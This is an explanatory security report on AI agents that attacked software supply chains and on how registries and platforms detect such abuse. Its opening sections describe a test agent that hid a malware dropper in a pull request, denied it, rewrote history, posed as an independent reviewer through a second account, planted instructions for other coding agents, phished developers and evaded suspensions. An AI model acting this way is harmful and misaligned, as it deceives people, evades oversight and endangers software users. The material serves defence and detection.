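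The agent searched GitHub for keywords from the exercise and mistook a project it found for part of the scenario. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork and reports that the agent was also misled by the developer's email address, which used a domain the agent had already seen in its test machine's record of recent lookups. The agent concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a machine in the exercise.

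The agent opened a GitHub account and submitted a pull request that was supposed to fix a crash. Red Sky Alliance's *Mythos 5* describes the change as a working bug fix with a hidden dropper, a small program that fetches and installs malware. A maintainer who tested only whether the crash was fixed would not have found the dropper.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied that its change downloaded or ran anything, replaced the malicious code and rewrote the branch's history. It also said the earlier code had been left in by accident from private testing. According to Red Sky Alliance, the agent went through three versions of the payload as each was caught.

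The same agent then used a second account to join the discussion, posing as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the code and found no malware. Willison transcribes a summary of the agent's reasoning, which shows that it planned to post the review a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would not look coordinated. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

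Demir later told Reuters that the replies had made him doubt his conclusion, and that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons, and nobody who used the project received the code.

The pull request was only one of several routes to the same goal:

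- In an issue on another of the developer's projects, the agent hid instructions meant for the developer's own coding agent, Claude Code.
- It emailed two developers under invented identities and sent files through an online transfer service. Some of the messages contained malicious downloads intended to capture GitHub credentials, with which the agent could have merged the change itself.
- It posted a message in the style of an automated bot, addressed to the next AI agent that read the page, which described the pull request as approved and waiting to be merged.

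GitHub could have seen the pull request, the hidden instructions and the fake bot message, but not the emails. A maintainer who received one could have connected it to the pull request more easily than GitHub could.

GitHub suspended one account after the agent had created several malicious repositories. The agent appealed the suspension and used Tor and other proxy services to help create more accounts. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. An account can therefore pass from one agent to another with no break in its login history, and suspending it may affect several runs at once, or none if they have already stopped using it.

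On the morning of 28 July, AISI's own network monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor. Staff found the pull request, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI and GitHub removed the remaining material before AISI published its report on 4 August, so some of it may have been online for about a week.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although the technical paper records that the agent briefly had access to the sandbox of an outsider who tested its code. AISI adds that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because a person was alert, not because a technical barrier stopped the agent. That seems right, since the pull request had already received an apparently independent endorsement and a maintainer with less help might well have accepted it.

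It is less clear how much the case reveals about agents in general. AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people. In some of the runs it had also given them the wrong prompt, which led them to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. But a tendency to attack any reachable target does not fully explain the use of a second identity and a carefully timed review. AISI, as quoted in Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, says this is the first time it has seen such severe deception of a real person without prompting.

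### Malicious models from an ARTEX agent

ARTEX is an AI agent system for offensive security work. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point had found criminals abusing it by early November. Later that month JFrog, the software-security company that had analysed js-logger-pack, found an ARTEX agent publishing malware on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings.

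On 24 November a new account published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". The name suggested an adjusted version of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, but the files contained a program for stealing credentials. There were three ways for it to run:

| Where the code was | What would set it off | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Python files that the model's settings pointed to | Loading the model with permission to run its own code | Withholding that permission |
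| Two files in pickle, a Python storage format that can contain commands | Opening the files without safety checks | The default settings in PyTorch 2.6 or later |
| The chat template, which arranges a user's messages for the model | Processing the template outside a sandbox | The sandbox built into Hugging Face's transformers library |

Someone with current software and default settings would therefore have been safe. The more likely victims were servers that load many models automatically and whose owners allow custom code so that unusual models will work.

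On such a server the program would collect passwords and keys from the settings of running processes, along with the token that identifies the server to the rest of its cluster. The program carried a Hugging Face token with write permission and saved what it found as a new file in the attacker's own repository, so the attacker had no separate server to receive the data. From the victim's network this would look like a machine that both downloads models from Hugging Face and uploads to it, similar to the js-logger-pack case that Satou described. A server that only runs models has no reason to upload them, so its owner could block uploads without losing anything.

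The program first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, when the agent tested it on the machine where it was made. The test succeeded and sent the agent's own secrets to Hugging Face, including the key for its language model, a database password and its task list. JFrog learned from these that the agent was part of ARTEX and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which it accessed through a reseller. The same machine was also operating a phishing server and a pool of relays that sent traffic through home internet connections. JFrog did not learn who was directing the agent.

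The reseller makes it harder to trace the attacker through OpenAI. OpenAI would probably have seen the reseller as its customer, so it might need the reseller's records to find out whose agent it was.

The account then created nine malformed repositories, named "toktest1" to "toktest9", to probe how software loads a tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for a model. Five hours after publishing the first model, the attacker published a second under a new username, calling it "mistral-7b-utterance" after a French company's models. It had no weights, the numbers that make up a model, and no pickle files for a scanner to flag, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The program inside looked for particular storage folders and database settings, which suggests that the attacker was targeting one company's model-serving platform.

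Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. They were the two models, the nine tests and two empty repositories for receiving stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a victim other than the agent itself.

The second model shows how a narrow check can miss something obvious. A model with seven billion parameters usually takes up about 14 GB, but this repository contained none of that data. A rule that compared the size implied by the name with the size of the files would have flagged it, whatever was in the code. The rule would also flag some legitimate repositories that hold only settings, a tokenizer or a small add-on for another model, so it would work better if it applied only to repositories that also contain their own code.

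### Signals that ordinary malware shares

Most of the signs that could have exposed these agents would also expose a human attacker. All three used new accounts, as did many of the human campaigns since 2022. Within hours, the ARTEX account changed its name from "hfusr5488184", which looks automatically generated, to one that looks like a person's. Its internal account number stayed the same, so a platform that tracks accounts by number could still follow it, but a researcher relying on a list of suspicious usernames would lose track of it.

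The ARTEX agent borrowed the names of well-known model families, while Mythos 5 took an unclaimed package name that it expected its target to request. Registries can search for near-copies of popular names, but that would not have found the Mythos 5 package, because its name resembled nothing on PyPI. The closest thing to a signal would have been earlier failed requests for that name, but the user who made such requests in this case was fictional.

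Both kinds of attacker also use code that runs before anyone inspects it. The PyPI package ran its code during installation, as js-logger-pack had through its installation script, and the ARTEX models ran theirs while loading. The pull request, however, needed a person's approval first, so that agent had to persuade someone.

Other malicious models found on Hugging Face in 2026 are a useful comparison. Their publishers are unidentified, so we are assuming that people, not agents, made them.

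HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the most widely downloaded of these. Its publisher imitated the name of an OpenAI release and copied the release's description almost word for word. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) covers a fake version of a Chinese model that, like the second ARTEX model, had no weights. It stayed up for three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it when researchers found it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes the third set, five models found in a scan by malspark, another group of security researchers. In two of them, the malware came after the real weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads.

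| Upload | Disguise | Real weights? | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX, November | Names of Llama and Mistral models | No | No known victims |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | Posed as a Qwen2 model | No | 108 |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter, May | Name and description of an OpenAI release | Not reported | Over 200,000 |
| Two models with hidden malware, November | "Uncensored" versions of popular models | Yes | 1,946 |

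The ARTEX agent's disguise was therefore no better than its competitors', and probably worse than most. The privacy-filter malware appeared on the list of trending repositories, but the ARTEX models seem to have reached nobody.

The malspark scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million public model repositories, a rough base rate of 1.5 in a million. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 3,270 of those repositories. There are certainly more malicious models than the scan found, because it checked for only certain techniques. But even if they were a hundred times as common, false positives would outnumber correct detections by more than six to one.

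### Signals that may be particular to agents

**Rapid test uploads.** The ARTEX agent ran its malware 14 seconds after publishing it, then put up nine numbered tests on the live platform. Human malware authors also test in public; SafeDep, for instance, traced js-logger-pack back to a harmless trial version. The ARTEX case stands out for its pace and the agent's apparent indifference to being seen. A platform could look for new accounts that create a series of broken, nearly identical repositories within a few hours. Developers' automated tests produce much the same pattern, so a match is a reason to inspect the repositories' contents, not to suspend the account.

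**Self-exposure.** The agent tested the stealer on a machine that held its own keys, where a careful person would have used an empty one. It also named files "configuration_evil.py" and "modeling_evil.py". The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had also given scripts revealing names, ending in "_c2". Attackers can easily change such names, so searching for them is useful only as long as agents keep using them.

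JFrog attributes the campaign to an agent because the leaked data came from one. Without the leak, the two models would have looked like the work of a somewhat clumsy person and been counted as ordinary malware. The other two agents were taking tests whose organisers kept complete logs. These cases therefore don't show that agents usually expose themselves. An agent that published malware without leaking anything, for an operator who didn't disclose its role, could be among the unidentified publishers in the table above.

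**Sustained argument.** The GitHub agent answered every objection, changed its code to match its denials and supplied its own supporter. Most people who submit malware to a small project would presumably give up once someone had publicly identified it, though there are exceptions. In the years before a backdoor was discovered in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in March 2024, several accounts with little history pressed its maintainer to share control of the project. The organisers of that campaign had to persist for years, whereas the agent ran a cruder version in 34 hours.

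GitHub could check the traces of this argument without judging who was right. Someone accused an account of malware, the account rewrote its branch, and another new account with no connection to the project endorsed it within minutes. Each step can have an innocent explanation, since contributors routinely rewrite a branch after a review and users do speak up for fixes they want. But the whole sequence is rare enough to justify holding the merge until a second maintainer has looked at the original code, which GitHub may still have even if the contributor has replaced it.

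**Persistence after refusal.** Mythos 5 took hundreds of actions trying one email provider after another, and the GitHub agent appealed its suspension while opening other accounts. In February, hackerbot-claw, an account run at least partly by AI, showed the same persistence. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) attributes 14 pull requests to it in about 37 hours of activity. Repeated refusals are useful evidence only if somebody can connect them. Each email provider that rejected Mythos 5 saw one failed registration, and PyPI saw little of the search until the model used a working address there.

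## Scanning what is uploaded

A scanner examines the uploaded file, so a platform can use it without knowing who sent the file. This helps against AI agents because a program that steals passwords does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it. Scanning probably led to the quick removal of Mythos 5's package from PyPI, but it produced no warning about the second ARTEX model on Hugging Face.

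### One package through the pipeline

A full scanning pipeline starts with checks that take milliseconds and ends with human review. The steps below combine practices from several platforms and security companies. As an example, suppose the upload is js-logger-pack, the npm package whose malware stored stolen folders on Hugging Face.

The first checks cover metadata, such as the package's name, version, publisher and list of files. A name one letter away from a popular package's would raise an alarm, but "js-logger-pack" would probably pass. A change in how a project publishes can also be a clue. Many projects use trusted publishing, in which the registry gives the project's build system a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. GitHub notes that if such a project suddenly publishes without trusted publishing, other developers take that as a reason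 to investigate.

Static rules then search the files without running them. Some look for exact traces of known malware. After the first Shai-Hulud worm, npm began blocking uploads containing the worm's known traces, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). A second version of the worm still got through two months later. Other rules look for suspicious behaviour, such as an installation script that starts a separate process, and one of these could have flagged js-logger-pack. Legitimate packages also run installation scripts, for instance to compile code for the user's processor, so a match is only a reason to look further.

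The next step is to install the package on a disposable machine and record what happens. The record for js-logger-pack would show it downloading a program from Hugging Face, which a logging tool has no need to do.

A language model can then compare the code with the package's description and explain any mismatch to a reviewer. But the package could contain a prompt injection, such as a comment written to make the model approve it, so the model's approval shouldn't cancel an alarm from an earlier step.

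Finally, a person looks at the evidence and either releases the package or quarantines it. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that a quarantined project disappears from the index that installers read and that its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it. Before PyPI had this option, its administrators relied mainly on deletion, which they could rarely undo.

The order of the steps matters because the later ones take more work. npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day. If 1% of them reached reviewers by mistake and each took five minutes to clear, reviewers would spend a combined 25 hours on them every day.

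### What the platforms run

**npm.** GitHub, which owns npm, wrote in April 2026 that it scanned every version of every package and that a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted. On 28 July it announced that it would scan packages before anyone could install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) gives a typical delay of five minutes, rising to 15 or more at busy times. npm then publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The publisher of a blocked package may receive a notice with the option to appeal.

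In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes the change but doubts that people can confirm hundreds of detections a day within five minutes, so it concludes that npm must now be blocking packages automatically. That doesn't quite follow, because five minutes could be the usual delay for packages that raise no alarm, while doubtful ones wait longer. The announcement doesn't specify whether a person confirms each block, and it gives no catch rate or false-positive rate.

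The announcement also introduced a label for "dual-use" packages, such as security-testing tools, which scanners can mistake for malware. Developers must declare the dual use in the package's metadata and add a file explaining the legitimate use. OpenSourceMalware points out that no attacker will volunteer to do this. The label therefore won't help reviewers find malicious packages, though it may help them clear legitimate ones faster.

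PyPI, the Python package registry, relies heavily on outsiders to find malware. Security researchers scan new packages and report what they find through a dedicated channel, and any logged-in user can report a project through a web form. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety employee, with help from volunteer administrators. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days.

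Those times start when somebody reports the malware, so they leave out the time before anyone notices it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives both parts for two attacks in which malicious releases of popular packages stole credentials:

| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| litellm | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

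People and automated systems downloaded the malicious litellm versions more than 119,000 times before the quarantine. In the telnyx case, PyPI's software quarantined the package automatically after reports from trusted researchers carried enough weight to trigger it. This took longer than the litellm response, where 13 user reports had sped up the review. Two cases don't show which method is usually faster, but an automatic quarantine that depends on reports can't start until those reports arrive.

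Developers can avoid much of this risk by waiting before they install new versions. Since July, GitHub's update tool Dependabot has by default waited until a new version has been public for three days before proposing a routine update, according to GitHub's summary of its recent changes. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious releases. Waiting only helps if somebody examines the package in the meantime, though, and if every developer waited, detection would depend entirely on scanners.

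When someone creates a project, PyPI itself checks whether the name imitates an existing one. It also rejects certain deceptive ZIP archives, the format Python packages usually come in. Two programs can extract different files from such an archive, so a scanner might check harmless files while the installer unpacks others. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone had used this trick on PyPI. PyPI has since added stricter checks for similar discrepancies.

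A package lists its dependencies both in the package file and in the metadata submitted with the upload. In April 2026, PyPI still did not compare the two lists. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, an installer could therefore fetch dependencies that a scanner relying on PyPI's public data would never check.

In July 2026, PyPI also stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old. An attacker with a stolen token could otherwise add a malicious file to an old version that people already trusted. The staff first checked what the rule would break, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). Among the 15,000 most popular packages, they found 56 (about 0.4%) that had added files late to support a new version of Python, which is one common reason for doing so. Developers at a packaging conference thought it acceptable to make those projects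 publish a new version instead. Few other rules in this area come with such an estimate.

**Hugging Face.** Hugging Face scans every file with ClamAV, a free antivirus program, each time someone saves a change. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has extended it to detect dangerous code in common model formats. Hugging Face also displays results from JFrog's model scanner and, since October 2025, from VirusTotal (2025), which uses a language model to explain what code does.

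If a scanner flags a file as unsafe, visitors see a warning. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. A missing warning therefore doesn't show that a file is safe.

JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* acknowledges that JFrog's scanner and Hugging Face may each label a model dangerous when the other does not. Legitimate models can contain code too, so JFrog's tool tries to reduce false positives by analysing what the code does, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

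**GitHub repositories.** GitHub's documented scanning of ordinary repositories focuses on leaked secrets and malicious dependencies. Honey's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes alerts that warn a project's owner when the project uses a package known to be malicious, but the owner has to turn them on. These alerts would not detect a payload that is only stored in a repository, and most attackers in Recorded Future's study used GitHub to store payloads.

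### Secret scanning

Secret scanners look for passwords, tokens and keys in files. Platforms introduced them mainly to protect careless developers, but they can also find credentials that a thief has uploaded.

The simplest method is to search for patterns. Many companies issue tokens with a fixed prefix and length. One common type of GitHub token, for example, starts with "ghp_", and a short rule can find every string of that form. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* explains that passwords have no standard form, so rules for them produce many false alarms. GitHub now uses a language model to find possible passwords from their context. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a further step in which a model checks how the code uses a possible password, which helps to tell real passwords from similar strings.

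The scanner can then check whether a token works by using it to send the issuer a harmless request, such as asking which account it belongs to. Hugging Face runs the TruffleHog scanner on every upload and emails the uploader only about secrets that pass this check. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* warns that a secret that fails the check may still be dangerous, because a network error can also cause a failure.

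The last step is to revoke the token so that the issuer stops accepting it. GitHub has scanned for and revoked secrets since 2015, according to its *Securing the open source supply chain by scanning for package registry credentials*. It also runs a service that revokes leaked GitHub tokens people report, wherever they find them, including on paste sites. In March 2026, GitHub extended this service to more types of token.

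Published accuracy figures for secret scanning are hard to compare. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Meli and colleagues that combined pattern matching with a test for randomness and found secrets in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories, with 99.29% accuracy. A later machine-learning system scored 86.7% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse detector, because accuracy includes the harmless strings a detector correctly ignores, which can push it close to 100%, and F1 leaves them out.

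Secret scanning works on stolen data because changing even one character of a token makes it useless, whereas an attacker can rewrite malware until no rule matches it. A thief can still encode or encrypt the file that contains the token, and the Shai-Hulud worms encoded their files. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were less consistent about this, and HiddenLayer found working credentials in their two public repositories.

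But a scanner that finds such a token may warn the wrong person. Hugging Face emails whoever uploaded the file, which in this case would have been an account that the agents controlled. GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) says that its monitoring links a public leak to a company if an employee made the commit or the committer's email address belongs to the company. This would work when a worm publishes secrets from an employee's own account. It would miss an attacker who uses a new account, and it could point to the wrong company in a case like the second Shai-Hulud worm, which put one victim's secrets in another's repository. It would be better to warn the token's issuer, which knows whose token it is and can revoke it without finding out who uploaded it.

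Attackers also use secret scanners. Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) reports that the first Shai-Hulud worm downloaded TruffleHog to search its victims' machines for secrets, then tried to confirm which ones worked. A thief may therefore find a credential in a public file as quickly as a defender does, so it must be revoked quickly.

### Tests for hidden payloads

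Attackers often encode or compress a payload so that simple text searches miss it. Scanners look for this in part by measuring entropy, which is high when the characters in a piece of data are varied and evenly distributed. If $p_i$ is the share of the data that consists of character $i$, the entropy in bits per character is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Six of the eight letters in "password" appear once, with a share of 1/8 each, and "s" appears twice, with a share of 1/4. Each of the six adds $\tfrac{1}{8} \times 3 = 0.375$ bits and the "s" adds $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = 0.5$, for a total of 2.75. The random string "k7Qz9xWb" has eight different characters and scores 3 bits, the highest possible for its length. The difference is too small to be useful, so the test needs longer strings.

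On files of at least several kilobytes, typical scores are further apart:

| Data | Approximate entropy, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| One character repeated | 0 |
| English text | 4 to 4.5 |
| Compressed or encrypted data written as base64 | 6 |
| ZIP archives and JPEG images | nearly 8 |
| Encrypted data | nearly 8 |

Compressed files score high on an entropy test because compression removes repetition. If some byte values were still much more common than others, the compression program could have given them shorter codes and made the file smaller. Good encryption also produces evenly distributed bytes, so the test can't distinguish an encrypted payload from an ordinary compressed photo. On a package registry, it would flag nearly every upload because npm and Python packages are compressed archives.

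Base64 uses only 64 different characters, so its entropy can hardly exceed 6 bits per character. A scanner that raises an alarm only above 7 bits would miss any encrypted payload encoded in base64 first.

Scanners can avoid both problems by unpacking the data before measuring it. They look for signs of a known format, undo that layer and examine the result, then repeat until they reach readable content or something they can't open. Gzip data, for example, begins with the same three bytes, which become "H4sI" in base64. A scanner that finds a long string starting with those characters can decode it, decompress it and search the text inside. The scanner needs limits on the number of layers and the total unpacked size, because a tiny archive can expand to fill a disk.

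This would have revealed the status messages that the agents had only compressed. The stolen secrets would have been harder to read because, according to noze, the agents also used XOR, which combines each byte with part of a key. A scanner without the key could remove the other layers, but the data would still be scrambled.

The location of unreadable data is often more informative than its score. Model weights belong in large binary files and images in image files. A long encoded string in a dataset's settings is harder to explain, and the agents hid programs there. Some legitimate datasets store images as base64 text, so an analyst would have to inspect the string before calling it an attack.

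### How well package scanners perform

The best-known early comparison of package scanners is *Bad Snakes*, which Vu, Newman and Meyers published in 2023. They interviewed PyPI's administrators and tested three scanners, including PyPI's own malware checks at the time. The administrators considered a false-positive rate of even 0.1% too high. The scanners' rates ranged from 15% to 97%, and stricter thresholds lowered them but made the scanners miss too much malware. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which presents a newer detector, PyGuard, cites a news report from the same year that a third of popular PyPI packages had been mistakenly flagged as malicious.

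*Bad Snakes* also found that outside researchers had filled the gap by scanning PyPI themselves, discarding the false alarms and reporting the rest. PyPI still works largely this way, but now has better tools for reporting and quarantining packages.

Newer detectors come much closer to what the administrators wanted. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested one on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, with the false-positive rate set to 0.1%. Each day, the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms. At about 2,500 packages a day, the actual false-positive rate was roughly 0.08%.

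More than half of the detector's alarms were correct, even though it found only about one malicious package per thousand. One person could check four or five alarms a day.

The same team ran a second trial on 1,596 packages that a large company used, and accepted a false-positive rate of 10%. This produced only 1.24 false alarms a day, presumably because those packages seldom released new versions. On the PyPI sample, the same rate would have produced about 250 a day. The acceptable rate therefore depends heavily on how many releases are scanned, so a company can use a much more sensitive scanner than a registry can.

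Even the base rate of malicious packages on npm is uncertain. GitHub says that hundreds of new packages contain malicious code every day, and that a false-positive rate of 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases. Earlier in 2026, the security company Sonatype counted around 46 malicious npm packages a day, according to OpenSourceMalware. If a scanner caught every malicious package and raised 300 false alarms a day, half of its alerts would be correct if there were 300 malicious packages a day, but only 13% if there were 46. The two organisations may be counting different things, such as spam packages or repeated versions. Until npm publishes its results, outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to what its reviewers see.

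Language models haven't clearly beaten simpler methods. *MalGuard* (2025) compared language models with small machine-learning models that judge packages from a list of measured features, such as the functions a package calls. With a comprehensive list, a small model reached comparable accuracy and was fast enough to check new packages as they arrived. A registry could reasonably run such a model on every package and use a language model only for those that look suspicious.

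*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) tested how well 13 language models could decide whether a package was malicious and identify which of 47 kinds of suspicious behaviour appeared in particular statements of its code. The study found a gap in performance between the two tasks. This matters for human review because a reviewer who gets a verdict without the right line of code has to search the package from the beginning. The study also cites earlier work in which language models often raised false alarms and gave inconsistent answers.

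*CHASE* (2026) uses language-model agents to analyze packages. They could follow a suspicious function from one file to another, as a human analyst would, but an agent with tools is also a more attractive target for instructions hidden in a package. Its tools should not allow it to release the packages it reviews.

All results from labelled collections probably make scanners look somewhat better than they are. The malicious examples are packages that somebody has already caught, so they include less of the malware that is hardest to detect. Live trials avoid this problem but can't measure recall, so the two kinds of test are most useful together. To get a better estimate, a registry could upload harmless test packages that imitate new methods of attack and count how many its scanner flags.

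### Where scanning fails

**Code downloaded later.** A scan of js-logger-pack's files would have missed the malware, because the package downloaded it only after installation. An attacker can also serve a harmless file during the scan and replace it later. A registry could treat any package that downloads and runs another program as suspicious, but many legitimate packages download compiled components this way.

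OpenSourceMalware also expects npm to miss packages whose first version is clean and whose payload comes in an update weeks later. This is less of a problem if npm does scan every version, because the update would go through the same scanner. This tactic would still get past a system that examines new packages closely and trusts established ones.

Timing also affects tests in isolation. Malware can wait for a certain date or run only in one country, and a five-minute scan leaves little time to detect this. npm's next major version will disable installation scripts by default, so attackers will probably move their code to the part of the package that runs when a developer uses it. A scanner that only installs packages would then miss that code, so it would also have to load them and call their functions.

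**Encrypted data.** A scanner can tell little about an encrypted file except that it couldn't read it. Platforms should record such files as unreadable rather than clean, particularly password-protected archives. They can't simply reject them, since people have good reasons to encrypt backups and private data.

**Small fragments.** The agents that attacked Hugging Face split programs across chains of short links. A fragment of 32 characters can't score more than 5 bits of entropy, because it has at most 32 different characters. It is also too short for most malware rules, as is a dead drop that holds only a server address. The scanner would have to collect related fragments before testing them, which requires some way to connect them, such as the account or the sequence of links.

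Antivirus programs look for harmful code, which a compressed folder of stolen documents doesn't contain. The private datasets in the js-logger-pack campaign could therefore have passed every malware scan. Secret scanning would help only if the documents included credentials and the scanner opened the folder.

**Sites without staff.** DSEWiki had one moderator, and many text-sharing sites probably have no more than that. Such a site could still run basic scans, because ClamAV is free and a short list of token patterns would run on almost any server, but someone would have to handle the alerts. The most practical option may be to reject posts that contain a recognisable live token, which needs no daily review. That would not block ordinary-looking messages like the thousands that the agents left on DSEWiki.

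Testing a package in isolation means running code that may be hostile, and attackers can exploit the scanner that runs it. If the test machine has no internet connection, malware that downloads its payload may do nothing, and the scanner will record a harmless installation. If the machine is online, the malware can send out whatever it finds there, as happened to the security company whose scanner leaked its credentials to Mythos 5.

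A safer test machine holds no real credentials, has no route to the company's other systems and is deleted after each run. Its connections can go through a server that records each request and allows only the downloads the test needs. Some attacks will still get past this. The OpenAI agents escaped their test environment through a server that was supposed to provide only software packages. The scanner can also return invented replies, as Yao and colleagues did with Marsea. This avoids contact with the attacker, but the invented replies may not include the one the malware needs to continue.

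## Detecting abuse from account and access patterns

Behavioural detection uses a platform's upload and access logs, so it can still be used when a file is encrypted and scanning it reveals almost nothing. It works the same way whether the object is a stolen document, a fragment of a program or an empty repository. However, a lot of legitimate software also behaves oddly, which makes abuse harder to identify.

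### Turning log records into a score

A platform can draw on several kinds of record, and each unusual value has an innocent explanation:

| Input | What might stand out | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | An account that starts work minutes after it opens | Someone who signed up to fix one bug |
| Upload rate | Hundreds of uploads or pull requests in a day | A bot that updates dependencies |
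| Repositories | Dozens of them, all copies of other people's | A student working through examples |
| Readers of an object | One machine that requests a file hundreds of times an hour | A build server waiting for a change |
| Addresses and tokens | A token that moves from an office network to a rented server | A developer who moved a job to the cloud |

An account called ezmtebo combined several of these patterns in April 2026. It belonged to prt-scan, a campaign that tried to steal credentials from GitHub projects through malicious pull requests. According to Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor*, the account opened its first malicious pull request two minutes after it was registered and more than 475 within 26 hours. SafeDep's *prt-scan* reports that the account had no followers and 46 public repositories, all forks (copies of other projects).

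One way to combine such observations is to ask how much more common each one is among abusive accounts than among legitimate ones. If $b$ is the base rate and $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the observations, then

$$\frac{P(\text{abusive} \mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate} \mid x)} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \prod_i \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{abusive})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

as long as the observations are independent within each group. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each observation adds or subtracts points. Here is an example with invented figures:

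| Observation | Abusive accounts | Legitimate accounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two days old | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Every repository is a fork | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| No followers | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Over 100 pull requests in a day | 5% | 0.001% | 5,000 |

Suppose one account in 10,000 is abusive. The first three features are each mildly suspicious, and their combined ratio of 400 raises the probability of abuse from 0.01% to only about 4%. Adding the fourth, which almost never happens by accident, raises it above 99%.

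Treating signals as independent is usually wrong. Nearly every two-day-old account has no followers, so counting both facts separately overstates the evidence. A platform can avoid this by measuring combinations of signals directly or training a model on past cases, but both require enough confirmed cases.

Fixed thresholds are simpler. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma et al., 2026) uses them in rules for detecting several kinds of GitHub abuse. For example, its rule for finding repositories that fake activity to rank higher in searches requires many commits in a short period and few changed lines per commit. Requiring both avoids flagging busy projects, which make many commits but also change a lot of code. Across 392 labelled cases, every measure of performance was above 89%. But the cases were balanced between abusive and legitimate examples, so precision would be much lower on GitHub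 as a whole, where abuse is presumably far rarer.

Records of who reads an object can reveal abuse that upload records miss. Palo Alto Networks describes an August 2025 campaign in which an attacker used a disposable account to fork the official GitHub Desktop project and change one file, adding links to a malicious program. The attacker then bought adverts for a link that displayed this change under the official project's address. GitHub's access logs could presumably show a sudden stream of visitors from adverts to a single commit in an unknown fork, which would be suspicious even though one edit to one file is not.

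### Regular polling

Malware that waits for commands usually has to keep checking for them, which is called polling. A simple measure of how regular the checks are is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

If a machine requests a file at gaps of 58, 60, 61, 59 and 62 seconds, the mean gap is 60 seconds. The differences from the mean are −2, 0, 1, −1 and 2, and their squares average 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.4 seconds. Dividing by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.02.

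A second visitor's requests are separated by gaps of 5, 240, 31, 900 and 64 seconds. The mean gap is 248 seconds and the standard deviation is about 336, so the coefficient of variation is about 1.4. Evenly spaced requests would have a coefficient of 0, and requests that arrive independently at random times have a coefficient of about 1 on average. The second visitor's requests come in bursts separated by long pauses, as a person's often do.

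The measure is sensitive to interruptions. If the first machine misses one check, the log gains a 120-second gap and the coefficient rises from 0.02 to 0.32. Medians are more robust. The median of the six gaps is 60.5 seconds and the median distance from it is 1.5 seconds, so their ratio is still about 0.02.

Attackers can also vary the gaps on purpose. If malware picks each gap at random between 30 and 90 seconds, the coefficient is about 0.29, which is still low for a person. But if it draws the gaps from an exponential distribution, which takes one line of code, the coefficient is about 1 and the test doesn't detect it.

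Many attackers' programs make requests at fixed intervals. The program that Kane recovered from the Hugging Face intrusion checked for commands every seven seconds. *A Supply Chain Rat Exfiltrating to HuggingFace* describes malware that uploaded a screenshot every 60 seconds and looked for a new version of itself every 24 hours. A platform needs more time to measure the pattern when the interval is longer. Collecting five gaps between requests takes 35 seconds at a seven-second interval and five days at a 24-hour interval.

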